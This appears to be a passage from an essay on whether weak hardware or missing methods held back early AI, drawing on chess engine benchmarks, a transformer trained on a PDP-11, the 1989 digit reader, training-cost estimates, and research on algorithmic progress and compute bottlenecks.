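This would be the program that the slow-program argument asks for, one that gives a reasonable answer a day late. So the machines of 1975 could have run it, if we count disk storage. But somebody would have had to supply a billion suitable parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B on up to 9 trillion tokens, and a KL10 would have needed about 1.7 billion years for the same training.

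### Chess programs on old processors

Chess allows a cleaner comparison, because old and new programs play the same game and ratings measure the difference. *Measuring hardware overhang* appeared on the forum LessWrong in August 2020. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already powerful enough for a task but the available programs are not good enough to use that power.

The writer took Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs that did not use a neural network, and limited how many positions it could examine. In 10,000 simulated matches against slower versions of itself and older programs, its rating fell to about 2,850, Kasparov's level, at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). A 100 MHz Intel 486, on sale from 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. Deep Blue needed 480 special chips to play at the same level in 1997.

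These were simulations, not games on a real 486, and they kept the memory constant. The writer said in a comment on *Measuring hardware overhang* that Stockfish had used a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on such a machine.

A year later, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, by the same writer, repeated the work using measured speeds of Stockfish on old processors instead of MIPS ratings. The new estimate was that Stockfish could have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer in 1997. Chess programs of the time didn't reach that level on home computers until about 2006, so the better program was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress. The table gives part of the result.

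| Positions examined per move | Stockfish 8's rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

When the number of positions was halved, Stockfish lost only 14 points at the top of the range but 335 at the bottom. A good method therefore made up for a lot of missing speed, but it made up for less as the machine got slower.

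By this table, playing at Kasparov's level takes about 80,000 positions a move. A 386 processor of 1989 examined about 1,000 a second, so it would have needed 80 seconds a move, and serious tournaments allow around three minutes. On these figures, a computer could have matched him well before 1997. According to the essay, its matching of speeds to years before 2000 could be wrong by a factor of a few, and the 386 would have had far less memory than the test allowed. Even if each move would really have taken five or ten minutes, a home computer of 1989 could have played at about the world champion's level, though nobody had yet written the program to do it.

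*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* also compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the new one, while good home processors had become only eight times as fast over those eight years. Faster hardware explained 30 to 50 per cent of the gain in rating, and better programming explained the rest. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the split might differ at tournament speeds. But the experiment varied the program and the speed separately, which Thompson and colleagues could not do by fitting a line to historical ratings.

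In the same essay, the writer tested an old method on fast hardware by playing Rebel 6, a strong chess program of the 1990s, against Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games.

On an old processor, the older style of chess program worked better than a neural network. Leela Chess Zero, which judges positions with a network, reached a rating of about 3,000 on a simulated 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8, a program of the older style, needed only half as much computing power to play that well.

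### Training on a PDP-11

Stockfish and the small story models were already built when they were put on the old machines. Training a model on such a machine is a harder test, and at least one person has done it on real 1970s hardware. On the page for *ATTN/11*, a developer who goes by dbrll describes a transformer written in assembly language for a PDP-11/34A, a small computer that DEC sold alongside the PDP-10. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the kind of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It learns which earlier tokens matter most for each prediction.

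This network has 1,216 parameters. Its task is to reverse a row of eight digits, so that 4 7 4 9 6 3 6 5 becomes 5 6 3 6 9 4 7 4. This is harder for a network than it looks, because where each digit goes depends entirely on its position.

1. The developer first wrote the program in Fortran. It took 1,500 training steps to learn the task, which would have meant about 6.5 hours on the real machine.
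2. Giving different parts of the network different learning rates, chosen by hand, cut this to 600 steps and an estimated 2.5 hours.
3. Rewriting it in assembly language, with whole-number arithmetic and lookup tables instead of slow calculations, cut it to 350 steps and 5.5 minutes.

The final version got all ten of its test rows right and used 19.2 kilobytes of memory. Careful programming made training about 70 times faster on the same machine, so a first attempt may use far more computing power than a task needs. However, the developer worked out the arithmetic on a modern computer before moving it to the old one. Reversing digits is also very different from using language, and the network is about a million times smaller than Llama 3.2 1B.

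### The digit reader of 1989

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 parameters, learned from 7,291 small images, and took three days to train on a Sun workstation. In 2022, Karpathy rebuilt it and trained it in 90 seconds on a laptop, then asked how much ideas from the intervening 33 years could have improved it.

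He could not repeat the experiment exactly. The original images seem to be lost, so he made similar ones from a later collection, and he had to guess some details that the 1989 paper left out. The original network misread 102 of 2,007 test images, and his copy misread 82.

| Version | Misread test images |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| with a modern way of scoring its answers | 87 |
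| and a newer procedure for adjusting parameters | 72 |
| and training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| and dropout, with a simpler function in each neuron | 32 |
| The 1989 methods with about 50,000 training images | 54 |
| All the changes and about 50,000 images | 24 |

Dropout, which accounted for most of the last improvement in methods, switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't rely too much on any one of them. Shifting the training images helps the network recognise a digit that has moved slightly. Neither method requires a faster computer to run the finished network, and together the changes removed about 60 per cent of the errors. They made training almost four times as long, so in 1989 it would have taken nearly 12 days instead of three, which would still have been practical for a laboratory.

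More data alone also helped, and Karpathy called it an effective way to improve the 1989 system because the finished network would have run no slower. But training would have taken about three months at 1989 speeds, because his run made 100 passes through 50,000 images, about 30 times as many presentations as the original. Someone would also have had to label the extra images.

After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. A small transformer for images, with about as many parameters and operations as the 1989 network, did worse than the convolutional design. Many other inventions since 1989 help only with much larger networks. He concluded that if he were sent back to 1989, he could not have gone much further without a bigger computer.

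The original method already read about 95 per cent of digits correctly, so better methods and more data could help a lot without any change in scale. No conversation program in 1989 was that accurate, and halving its errors would not have been enough to make it work.

### Training a model of ten million parameters

We can estimate the cost of training a small language model from a standard rule:

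$$\text{training FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out how each parameter should change. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a set of training experiments published in September 2026, uses the same rule.

Take a model with ten million parameters and 200 million tokens of text. That is 20 tokens for each parameter, close to the ratio that DeepMind researchers recommended in 2022. The training costs

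$$6 \times 10^7 \times 2 \times 10^8 = 1.2 \times 10^{16} \text{ FLOP}$$

This takes 380 years at a million operations a second, about the speed of a KL10, and about two years at 200 million a second, the peak speed of one processor in a 1980s supercomputer.

Ordinary research machines of the late 1980s were much closer to the slower figure. The 1989 digit reader did about 64,000 multiplications and additions for each image. Including the computation needed for learning, its whole training comes to about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, or only 250,000 operations a second over three days. The language model would have taken nearly 200,000 times as much computation to train as the digit reader, which was one of the best-known neural networks of its day.

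Running the finished model would have been far easier than training it. Each token takes 20 million operations, which is 20 seconds on the slower machine, the KL10, and a tenth of a second on the faster one. A 20-token reply would take the KL10 nearly seven minutes, plus the time to read the question. At one byte per parameter the model needs 10 megabytes, about eight times what a PDP-10 program could address, so the machine would have had to fetch parts of it from disk. Training would need even more memory. The PDP-11 transformer kept its parameters in three forms during training, which took about eight bytes per parameter in total, so ten million parameters would need 80 megabytes.

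The text would also have been very expensive. Two hundred million tokens is about 150 million words, or 150 times the size of the Brown corpus of the 1960s.

On these assumptions, a 1975 laboratory could have run this model slowly but never trained it. By the late 1980s, someone with two years of supercomputer time could just about have trained it once. Asking for that much time would have been extraordinary, since the first run of a new method usually fails.

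### Whether a model this small could converse

The calculation matters only if a model with ten million parameters can write sensible text. Experiments with TinyStories, the collection of simple stories used to train the models on the old PCs, suggest that it can. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft Research had larger language models write the collection using words that a child of three or four would understand. They found that models with fewer than ten million parameters, trained on these stories, could write several paragraphs of consistent story with almost perfect grammar. Models with about 125 million parameters, trained on general text, rarely stayed coherent for more than a few words.

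A supercomputer of the 1980s could have trained a model that writes more coherent English than any program of that period.

But the models achieved this by handling a narrow range of subjects, such as toys, parks and kind mothers, much as SHRDLU had handled only a table of blocks. Experiments published by Dwarkesh Podcast suggest that small models also gain a lot from carefully chosen text, because they have little capacity to waste. People in 1975 could have written children's stories by hand, though not millions of them cheaply, and the resulting program would still only have continued children's stories.

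A general conversation seems to need much more computation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, discusses nanochat, Karpathy's recipe for training a small chat program as cheaply as possible. Matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks takes three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and costs 73 dollars. If the chips run at about 40 per cent of their top speed, that is roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly 3,000 times as much as for the ten-million-parameter model. Training would take more than 5,000 years on the supercomputer that needed two years for the smaller model.

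GPT-2 could write a fluent paragraph but often drifted off topic or contradicted itself. A model about as capable as GPT-2 is a fair guess at the minimum needed for wide-ranging conversation using today's published methods, though the real minimum may be higher. This is a guess because most researchers who train small models test grammar, stories or answers to multiple-choice questions, and seldom test whether a stranger could hold a five-minute conversation with the model.

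### Gains that grow with scale

If methods keep getting more efficient, the computing power needed for a conversation may fall until an old machine could supply it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which cites a 2024 study, training efficiency has improved about 2 to 6 times a year. At the lower rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about a thousand in ten years.

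Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether such gains are available at every scale. Better methods had reduced the computation needed for a given result about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. Gundlach's team trained small models and removed the period's main inventions, first one at a time and then all together, to measure how much extra computation each removal required.

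Most of the inventions improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but a model with all of the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the baseline. The baseline was an LSTM, the main kind of network for language before the transformer. Even with generous allowances for things the researchers did not test, such as better text, the total gain stayed below a factor of 100.

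The missing factor seems to come from scale. The researchers compared how well transformers and LSTMs of different sizes predicted text. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a factor of several hundred for the switch from LSTMs to transformers. A second change, a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of text, also mattered more in large models. Together, the two changes account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of an estimated 3,360-fold gain.

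At 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost exactly the compute needed to train the ten-million-parameter model, the gain could be as little as 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold improvement hardware would make in ten years if its performance doubled every two years. The experiments used transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, a range that includes this model's size, so the figure does not depend on a long extrapolation.

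The larger figures are much less certain because they depend on extending trends from small runs across about five powers of ten. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this extrapolation heroic, and reports that an earlier version of the analysis gave a figure of more than 20,000-fold at a somewhat larger budget. Gundlach and colleagues also accept that LSTMs might look less inefficient with better settings, because few people have studied how to scale them up.

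Other estimates of yearly progress vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier with less computation. Its researchers consider this method unreliable, with reason. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a 5¹²-fold reduction in compute, or about 244 million times.

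| Source | Yearly gain in training efficiency | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2 to 400 times, median about 10 | direct comparison of pairs of models |
| Epoch AI | about 10 times (80 per cent interval 2 to 50) | one researcher's best guess, all training |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | citing one study |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 2.1 times | 2012 to 2023, extrapolated to large budgets |
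| Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.57 times | 2019 to 2025, methods and text, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | about 1.3 times | learning methods since 2018, apart from the transformer |

Small experiments give the lowest estimates. In the runs behind the Dwarkesh Podcast figure, better text made training 12 times as efficient over six years, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The researchers suggest that the new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large amounts of computation usable, for example by preventing training from breaking down in large networks. A laboratory with a KL10 had too little computing power to run into that problem.

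These rates measure how much computation a recent method saves compared with a slightly older one, mostly at sizes that no early laboratory could approach. They also start from neural networks that already learned from text, so they cannot be extrapolated back to 1975. No such rate can compare a transformer with ELIZA, because extra computation would not have improved ELIZA.

The small experiments weaken the idea that modern methods would have transformed AI on the machines of the time, because much of those methods' advantage appears only with large amounts of compute. But researchers developed these methods for large computers, and few have had a reason to look for the best method at 10¹⁶ FLOP or below. The 70-fold gain on the PDP-11 and the 60 per cent cut in the digit reader's errors each came from one person working at the old scale.

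### A Turing test on an old budget

A direct experiment would settle more than these calculations can. Programmers would build the best conversation program they could within the computing limits of a chosen year, using anything learned since, and judges would then talk to it.

A KL10 running for a year provides about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP. With 20 tokens per parameter, the training rule gives

$$6 \times N \times 20N = 3 \times 10^{13}, \quad \text{so } N \approx 500{,}000$$

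That is enough to train a model with half a million parameters on 10 million tokens of text. The trained model would fit in a PDP-10's memory at one byte per parameter, but training takes eight bytes per parameter, so only about 150,000 parameters would fit without using the disk. A 1980s supercomputer running at 200 million operations a second for a year would provide about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, enough to train a model with roughly 7 million parameters.

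An entry could combine a small network with hand-written rules, a store of facts on disk and a search like SHRDLU's. It could take an hour over each reply if the judges saw only the finished transcript or if every witness had the same delay. Nobody would need an old computer. A modern graphics card could use up the larger training budget in minutes, so programmers could try thousands of designs, as long as each stayed within the limits.

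A small model that gave short, sulky answers might score well for the same reasons PARRY did. To guard against this, the judges should tell each witness some facts and ask what follows from them, as Weizenbaum suggested. ELIZA should be tested under the same conditions, as a baseline.

A program that did well on the 1975 budget would show that compute was not the binding constraint on conversation programs at that time, at least for training and running a known design. If programs succeeded only on the larger budget, compute would have stopped being the binding constraint some time in the 1980s, and then only for people with supercomputers. Failure on both budgets would be harder to interpret, because a better method might still exist. But it would mean that fifty years of ideas were not enough to make up for the hardware. The longer skilled people tried and failed, the less likely it would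 be that early researchers had merely overlooked a workable method.

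## Whether the methods could have been found without faster machines

Even if a modern conversation program could have run on a 1975 machine, someone would have had to invent it first. People who write one today draw on fifty years of results, most of them from experiments on faster machines. McCarthy, who blamed missing methods, still acknowledged in 1976 that the shortest path to AI might include a million-fold increase in processing power. If weak hardware kept researchers from finding the methods, then compute was part of what held the field back, even if the immediate problem was a lack of methods.

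### Discovery by trial

In his essay of the same year, Moravec argued that more computing power would let researchers try out inefficient methods and then improve them. He expected the gains to compound, because faster computers would run better compilers (which turn programs into efficient machine code) and better algebra programs such as Macsyma. These tools would then save researchers work on their next program.

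A slow machine limits how many ideas a researcher can test. Each run of the 1989 digit reader took three days, so LeCun's group would have needed two months to try twenty variants. Karpathy could have tried them in half an hour, because his runs took 90 seconds. Dropout, one of the changes that helped his copy, would have run on the 1989 workstation, yet researchers did not publish it until 2012. They may have lacked the insight, but the time each trial took could also explain the delay.

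A small machine can also make a good method look bad. Suppose that the errors of an old method and a new one depend on the compute *C* spent on training, in arbitrary units, like this:

$$E_{\text{old}} = C^{-0.1}, \qquad E_{\text{new}} = 4\,C^{-0.2}$$

With a thousand units, the new method makes twice as many errors as the old one. They make equally many at about a million units, and with a billion the new method makes half as many as the old one. A researcher with only a thousand units would reasonably drop the new method.

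These numbers are invented, and the best-studied real case is less extreme. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM shrank on small compute budgets but did not disappear at any size they tested. A careful researcher could also have spotted the better method early. In the example, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the new method's errors by 37 per cent and the old method's by 21 per cent. Anyone who tried both methods with 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute would see that the new one was catching up. But language-model researchers began making such comparisons routinely only around 2020.

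### Five methods and their dates

If compute or data held a method back, we would expect a long gap between the idea and its first success. If a method needed little compute and still came late, insight was probably missing. Most of the earlier dates in the table come from *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), with two corrections. Hooker gives 1988 for the last reinvention of backpropagation, which *Nature* published in 1986, and 1982 for the first convolutional network, which dates from 1980. Deciding what counts as a convincing win takes judgement.

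| Method | Year of the idea | Computers of the time | First convincing win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1958 | IBM 704, 0.04 MIPS | none in its single-layer form |
| Backpropagation | 1963, again in 1976 and 1986 | under 0.5 MIPS in 1963, about 1 MIPS in 1986 | 1989, handwritten digits |
| Convolutional network | 1980 | about 1 MIPS | 1989, handwritten digits; 2012, photographs |
| LSTM | 1997 | a few hundred MIPS | 2009, joined-up handwriting |
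| Transformer | 2017 | eight graphics chips, 85 trillion operations a second | 2017, translation |

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. A simple rule adjusts the weights after each mistake. But some tasks are beyond it. Suppose it should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a threshold *t*, this requires

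$$0 \le t, \qquad w_1 > t, \qquad w_2 > t$$

A perceptron switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs is greater than a threshold *t*. Suppose it has two inputs and should switch on only when exactly one of them is on. It stays off when neither input is on only if *t* is at least zero, and it switches on for either input alone only if the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are each greater than *t*. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2*t*, and so greater than *t*, which means the perceptron also switches on when both inputs are on. A faster computer would not change this. The network needs another layer of neurons between the inputs and the output, and Rosenblatt had no good way to train one.

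Backpropagation starts from the error in the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. This works only if the neurons respond smoothly. If neurons are either on or off, a small change in a weight usually changes nothing, so the calculation doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

It did not need a fast machine. In the 1986 paper that made backpropagation widely known, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams taught a network the relationships in two family trees. The network had about 600 weights and went through 100 examples 1,500 times. By the rule for training costs in the previous section, this took about

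$$6 \times 600 \times 100 \times 1{,}500 = 5.4 \times 10^8 \text{ FLOP}$$

or nine minutes on a KL10 of 1975. A hundred failed attempts would have added only 15 hours, and a machine a tenth as fast could have done a single run in an hour and a half. Researchers in the 1960s could have made this experiment if they had thought of it, so for backpropagation the missing input was insight.

Convolutional networks needed faster hardware and more data before they could handle difficult pictures. Kunihiko Fukushima published the first design in 1980, and LeCun's group trained one with backpropagation in 1989. It read digits well almost at once. Success with photographs came 23 years later, in 2012, when a network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest for labelling them, with an error rate of about 15 per cent against 26 per cent for the runner-up. It had learned from 1.2 million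 labelled pictures, a collection that did not exist before 2009. Its training required roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would have taken more than 60,000 years at the 250,000 operations a second that the 1989 workstation managed.

The history of the LSTM is harder to interpret. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed it to hold on to information over long sequences, which earlier recurrent networks did badly. It passed artificial memory tests in 1997 but did not win contests in reading joined-up handwriting until 2009, and large companies adopted it for speech and translation only in the mid-2010s. Computers became much faster over those years, but researchers also improved the method. In 2000 they gave the network a way to clear its memory, and in 2006 they found a way to train it on handwriting and speech without first dividing them into separate letters or sounds. We can't say how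 much of the 12-year gap between the memory tests and the contest wins is explained by faster computers and how much by each of these improvements.

The transformer had no gap, because the paper that introduced it also reported record results in translation. Barnett (2025) estimates in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that all the experiments in that paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight graphics chips. The 1980s supercomputer from the previous section would have needed about 6,700 years to run them.

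Researchers tend to invent methods for the machines they have, so the lack of a gap doesn't mean that the idea already existed and needed only the hardware. The transformer's designers wanted a network that could process all the words of a sentence at once, because LSTMs processed them one after another and left much of a graphics chip idle. Someone with a PDP-10 had no idle processors to use and little reason to think of such a design.

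The table also leaves out forgotten methods. If an idea failed on a small machine in 1970 and nobody tried it again, it has no winning date, so we can't count it.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her earliest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a programmable mechanical computer designed in 1837. Babbage never built it, partly because he had trouble making the parts precisely enough, and engineers had to rediscover its main ideas in the twentieth century.

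Her main example is neural networks. They need a huge number of multiplications, many of which a suitable machine could do at the same time. An ordinary processor works through its instructions largely in order and waits for data to arrive from memory along a single channel. Companies and laboratories tried to build special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but there were too few buyers to pay for improving them. Graphics processors, whose development was funded mostly by sales to people who played video games, turned out to be good at this kind of work. In 2012 a group at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another group solved the same task with a few graphics processors.

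Software mattered too. AI researchers mostly wrote in Lisp and Prolog, which suit rules and logic but are awkward for neural networks. Hooker thinks this helped keep rule-based AI popular from the 1960s to the mid-1980s.

She overstates how far the old machines held back neural networks. She writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors, but LeCun's group did so on a small task in 1989. Any general-purpose computer with enough memory can do the same calculations as a graphics processor, only more slowly. She also lists the Connection Machine among computers poorly suited to neural networks, but Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg ran backpropagation on it in 1987.

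Ideas can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on the history of language research, points out that researchers can direct the design of hardware, and that the ideas already dominant in a field shape its new tools. In early AI, for example, the Japanese government paid for machines that ran logic programs quickly because researchers already believed in logic programming.

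The hardware lottery explains less about the failure of early conversation programs than it seems to. It may explain why neural networks got so little attention. But rule-based programs had the languages, the funding and eventually computers designed for them, and they still could not converse, so their failure needs another explanation.

Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. It is also hard to judge how much harm the hardware lottery does. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes it as double-edged, since progress can speed up when many people work on whatever current machines do well, but they neglect ideas that don't fit. One such idea today may be text diffusion, a rival to the usual kind of language model that drafts a whole passage and refines it in steps. The same doubt applies to Sutton's lesson, because the general methods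 he saw winning may have succeeded partly because they suited the available chips.

### Moravec's model

Hanson asked whether AI would advance faster if a few researchers got all the computers. In March 1998 Moravec answered that giving the equipment of 99 per cent of laboratories to the other 1 per cent would increase their computing power 100-fold, which was worth about seven years of progress. But he thought the political reaction would cut the field's funding by 90 per cent. Hanson replied that by this logic the plan was still a good one. A tenth of the money divided among a hundredth of the researchers would give each of them ten times as much, which was worth more than three years of progress.

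Moravec then made a simple model. In year 1, an ordinary workstation runs at 100 MIPS. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a million times as much, and the cost of computing halves every year. A million is about 2²⁰, so workstations become fast enough after 20 doublings, which he placed in year 20. He began with 1,000 researchers, who each cost 100,000 dollars a year and have a workstation that costs the same.

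Now suppose that only *N* researchers keep their jobs and share the whole computer budget. Each has 1,000/*N* times as much computing power, so the hardware is ready in year

$$20 - \log_2\frac{1{,}000}{N}$$

The first three columns of the table are Moravec's. The last multiplies the number of researchers by the number of years.

| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year of full AI | Researcher-years |
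|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 workstations | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 workstations | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | a supercomputer worth 100 workstations | 14 | 140 |

These dates hold only if the smaller groups can make all the necessary discoveries in time. Ten people would have to do in 140 person-years what had taken the full group 20,000. Moravec did not believe they could, because he thought that progress depends on a lot of trial and error and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

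By the same formula, a single researcher would have suitable hardware in year 10. The model therefore shows when a finished program could run, but not when anyone would have found it. All four groups also have the same total computing power. Concentrating it allows bigger experiments but doesn't give the field more computing time overall.

If the discoveries took 20,000 researcher-years regardless of hardware, 500 people would need 40 years and ten people would need 2,000. Dismissing researchers would then be a disaster. To choose between these extremes, we have to know to what extent better computers can make up for having fewer people.

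Hanson asked how many trials the discoveries would take, what each would cost, and how the number of trials would depend on the number of researchers. A production function, the economist's formula for the output from any combination of inputs, would be even better. Here it would give the rate of successful trials for any number of researchers and any computer speed. He added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research, wait until the hardware was cheap enough, and then hire millions of people in one day.

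Moravec never supplied the formula. He had already conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, and the ten researchers in his model are in nearly that situation.

### Studies of today's laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate such a function for modern AI companies, in particular its elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of 0 corresponds to the formula at the start of the report in which the result equals the smaller input, so extra researchers are useless without extra compute. An elasticity of 1 corresponds to multiplying the two inputs. Above 1, either input can largely make up for a lack of the other.

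One estimate of how easily compute can replace researchers uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to this by buying much more compute per employee, compute and researchers must be fairly interchangeable. On this basis, the estimated elasticity of substitution between them was 2.58.

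But experiments meant to inform work on the largest models have to grow with those models. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, their estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first estimate implies that researchers who are short of compute can manage by choosing their experiments carefully, while the second implies that they can't, because they eventually have to test ideas at full size.

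The data are too poor to decide between these. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research compute at only one company in one year, and they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. This holds the number of large experiments constant, which may be why the second elasticity came out so close to zero. They warn that it could be badly wrong.

A year later, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, still called the evidence inconclusive, although Whitfill and Wu are both co-authors. They suggest that companies could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Since this would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling compute alone helped almost as much as doubling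 both, compute would be the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also names compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck, but leaves a full account to later research.

OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on compute for research and development in 2024, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Only 9.6 per cent went on the final training of models that it released. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. These companies therefore spent several times as much on development compute as on the final training of their released models. However, a company with plenty of compute may run unnecessary experiments, so we can't infer from its spending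 how many a discovery requires.

Barnett listed 36 methods used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used in the papers that introduced them. About half of the methods would have been possible even if nobody could use more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic.

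This seems to support the view that ideas matter more than machines, but only by modern standards. Training GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or more than 300,000 years on the 1980s supercomputer. Even a method that takes very little computation to run can take a lot to test. One example is byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into common pieces. Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a way to compress files. Researchers showed in 2016 that it improved translation, and by Barnett's estimate their experiments took 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 1,500 years on the same supercomputer.

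Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments that nobody published, so discovery took more compute than they show. But people who are short of compute also learn to use less of it, and he thinks that scarcity might lead them to different methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives some support to both points. DeepSeek, which has far less compute than its American rivals, has produced several methods that save it. But many of the most important advances, including the transformer, came from Google and OpenAI, which have the most compute. Compute may not be the reason, since the richest companies can also hire the best people. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

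Methods also take less computing to copy than to find. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Several other companies built similar models within months, and Epoch AI reports that some used several times less training compute. These companies knew before their first experiment that the approach could work. In 1975 nobody knew whether neural networks could learn to hold a conversation, so a laboratory trying to find out would also have needed computing for the attempts that failed.
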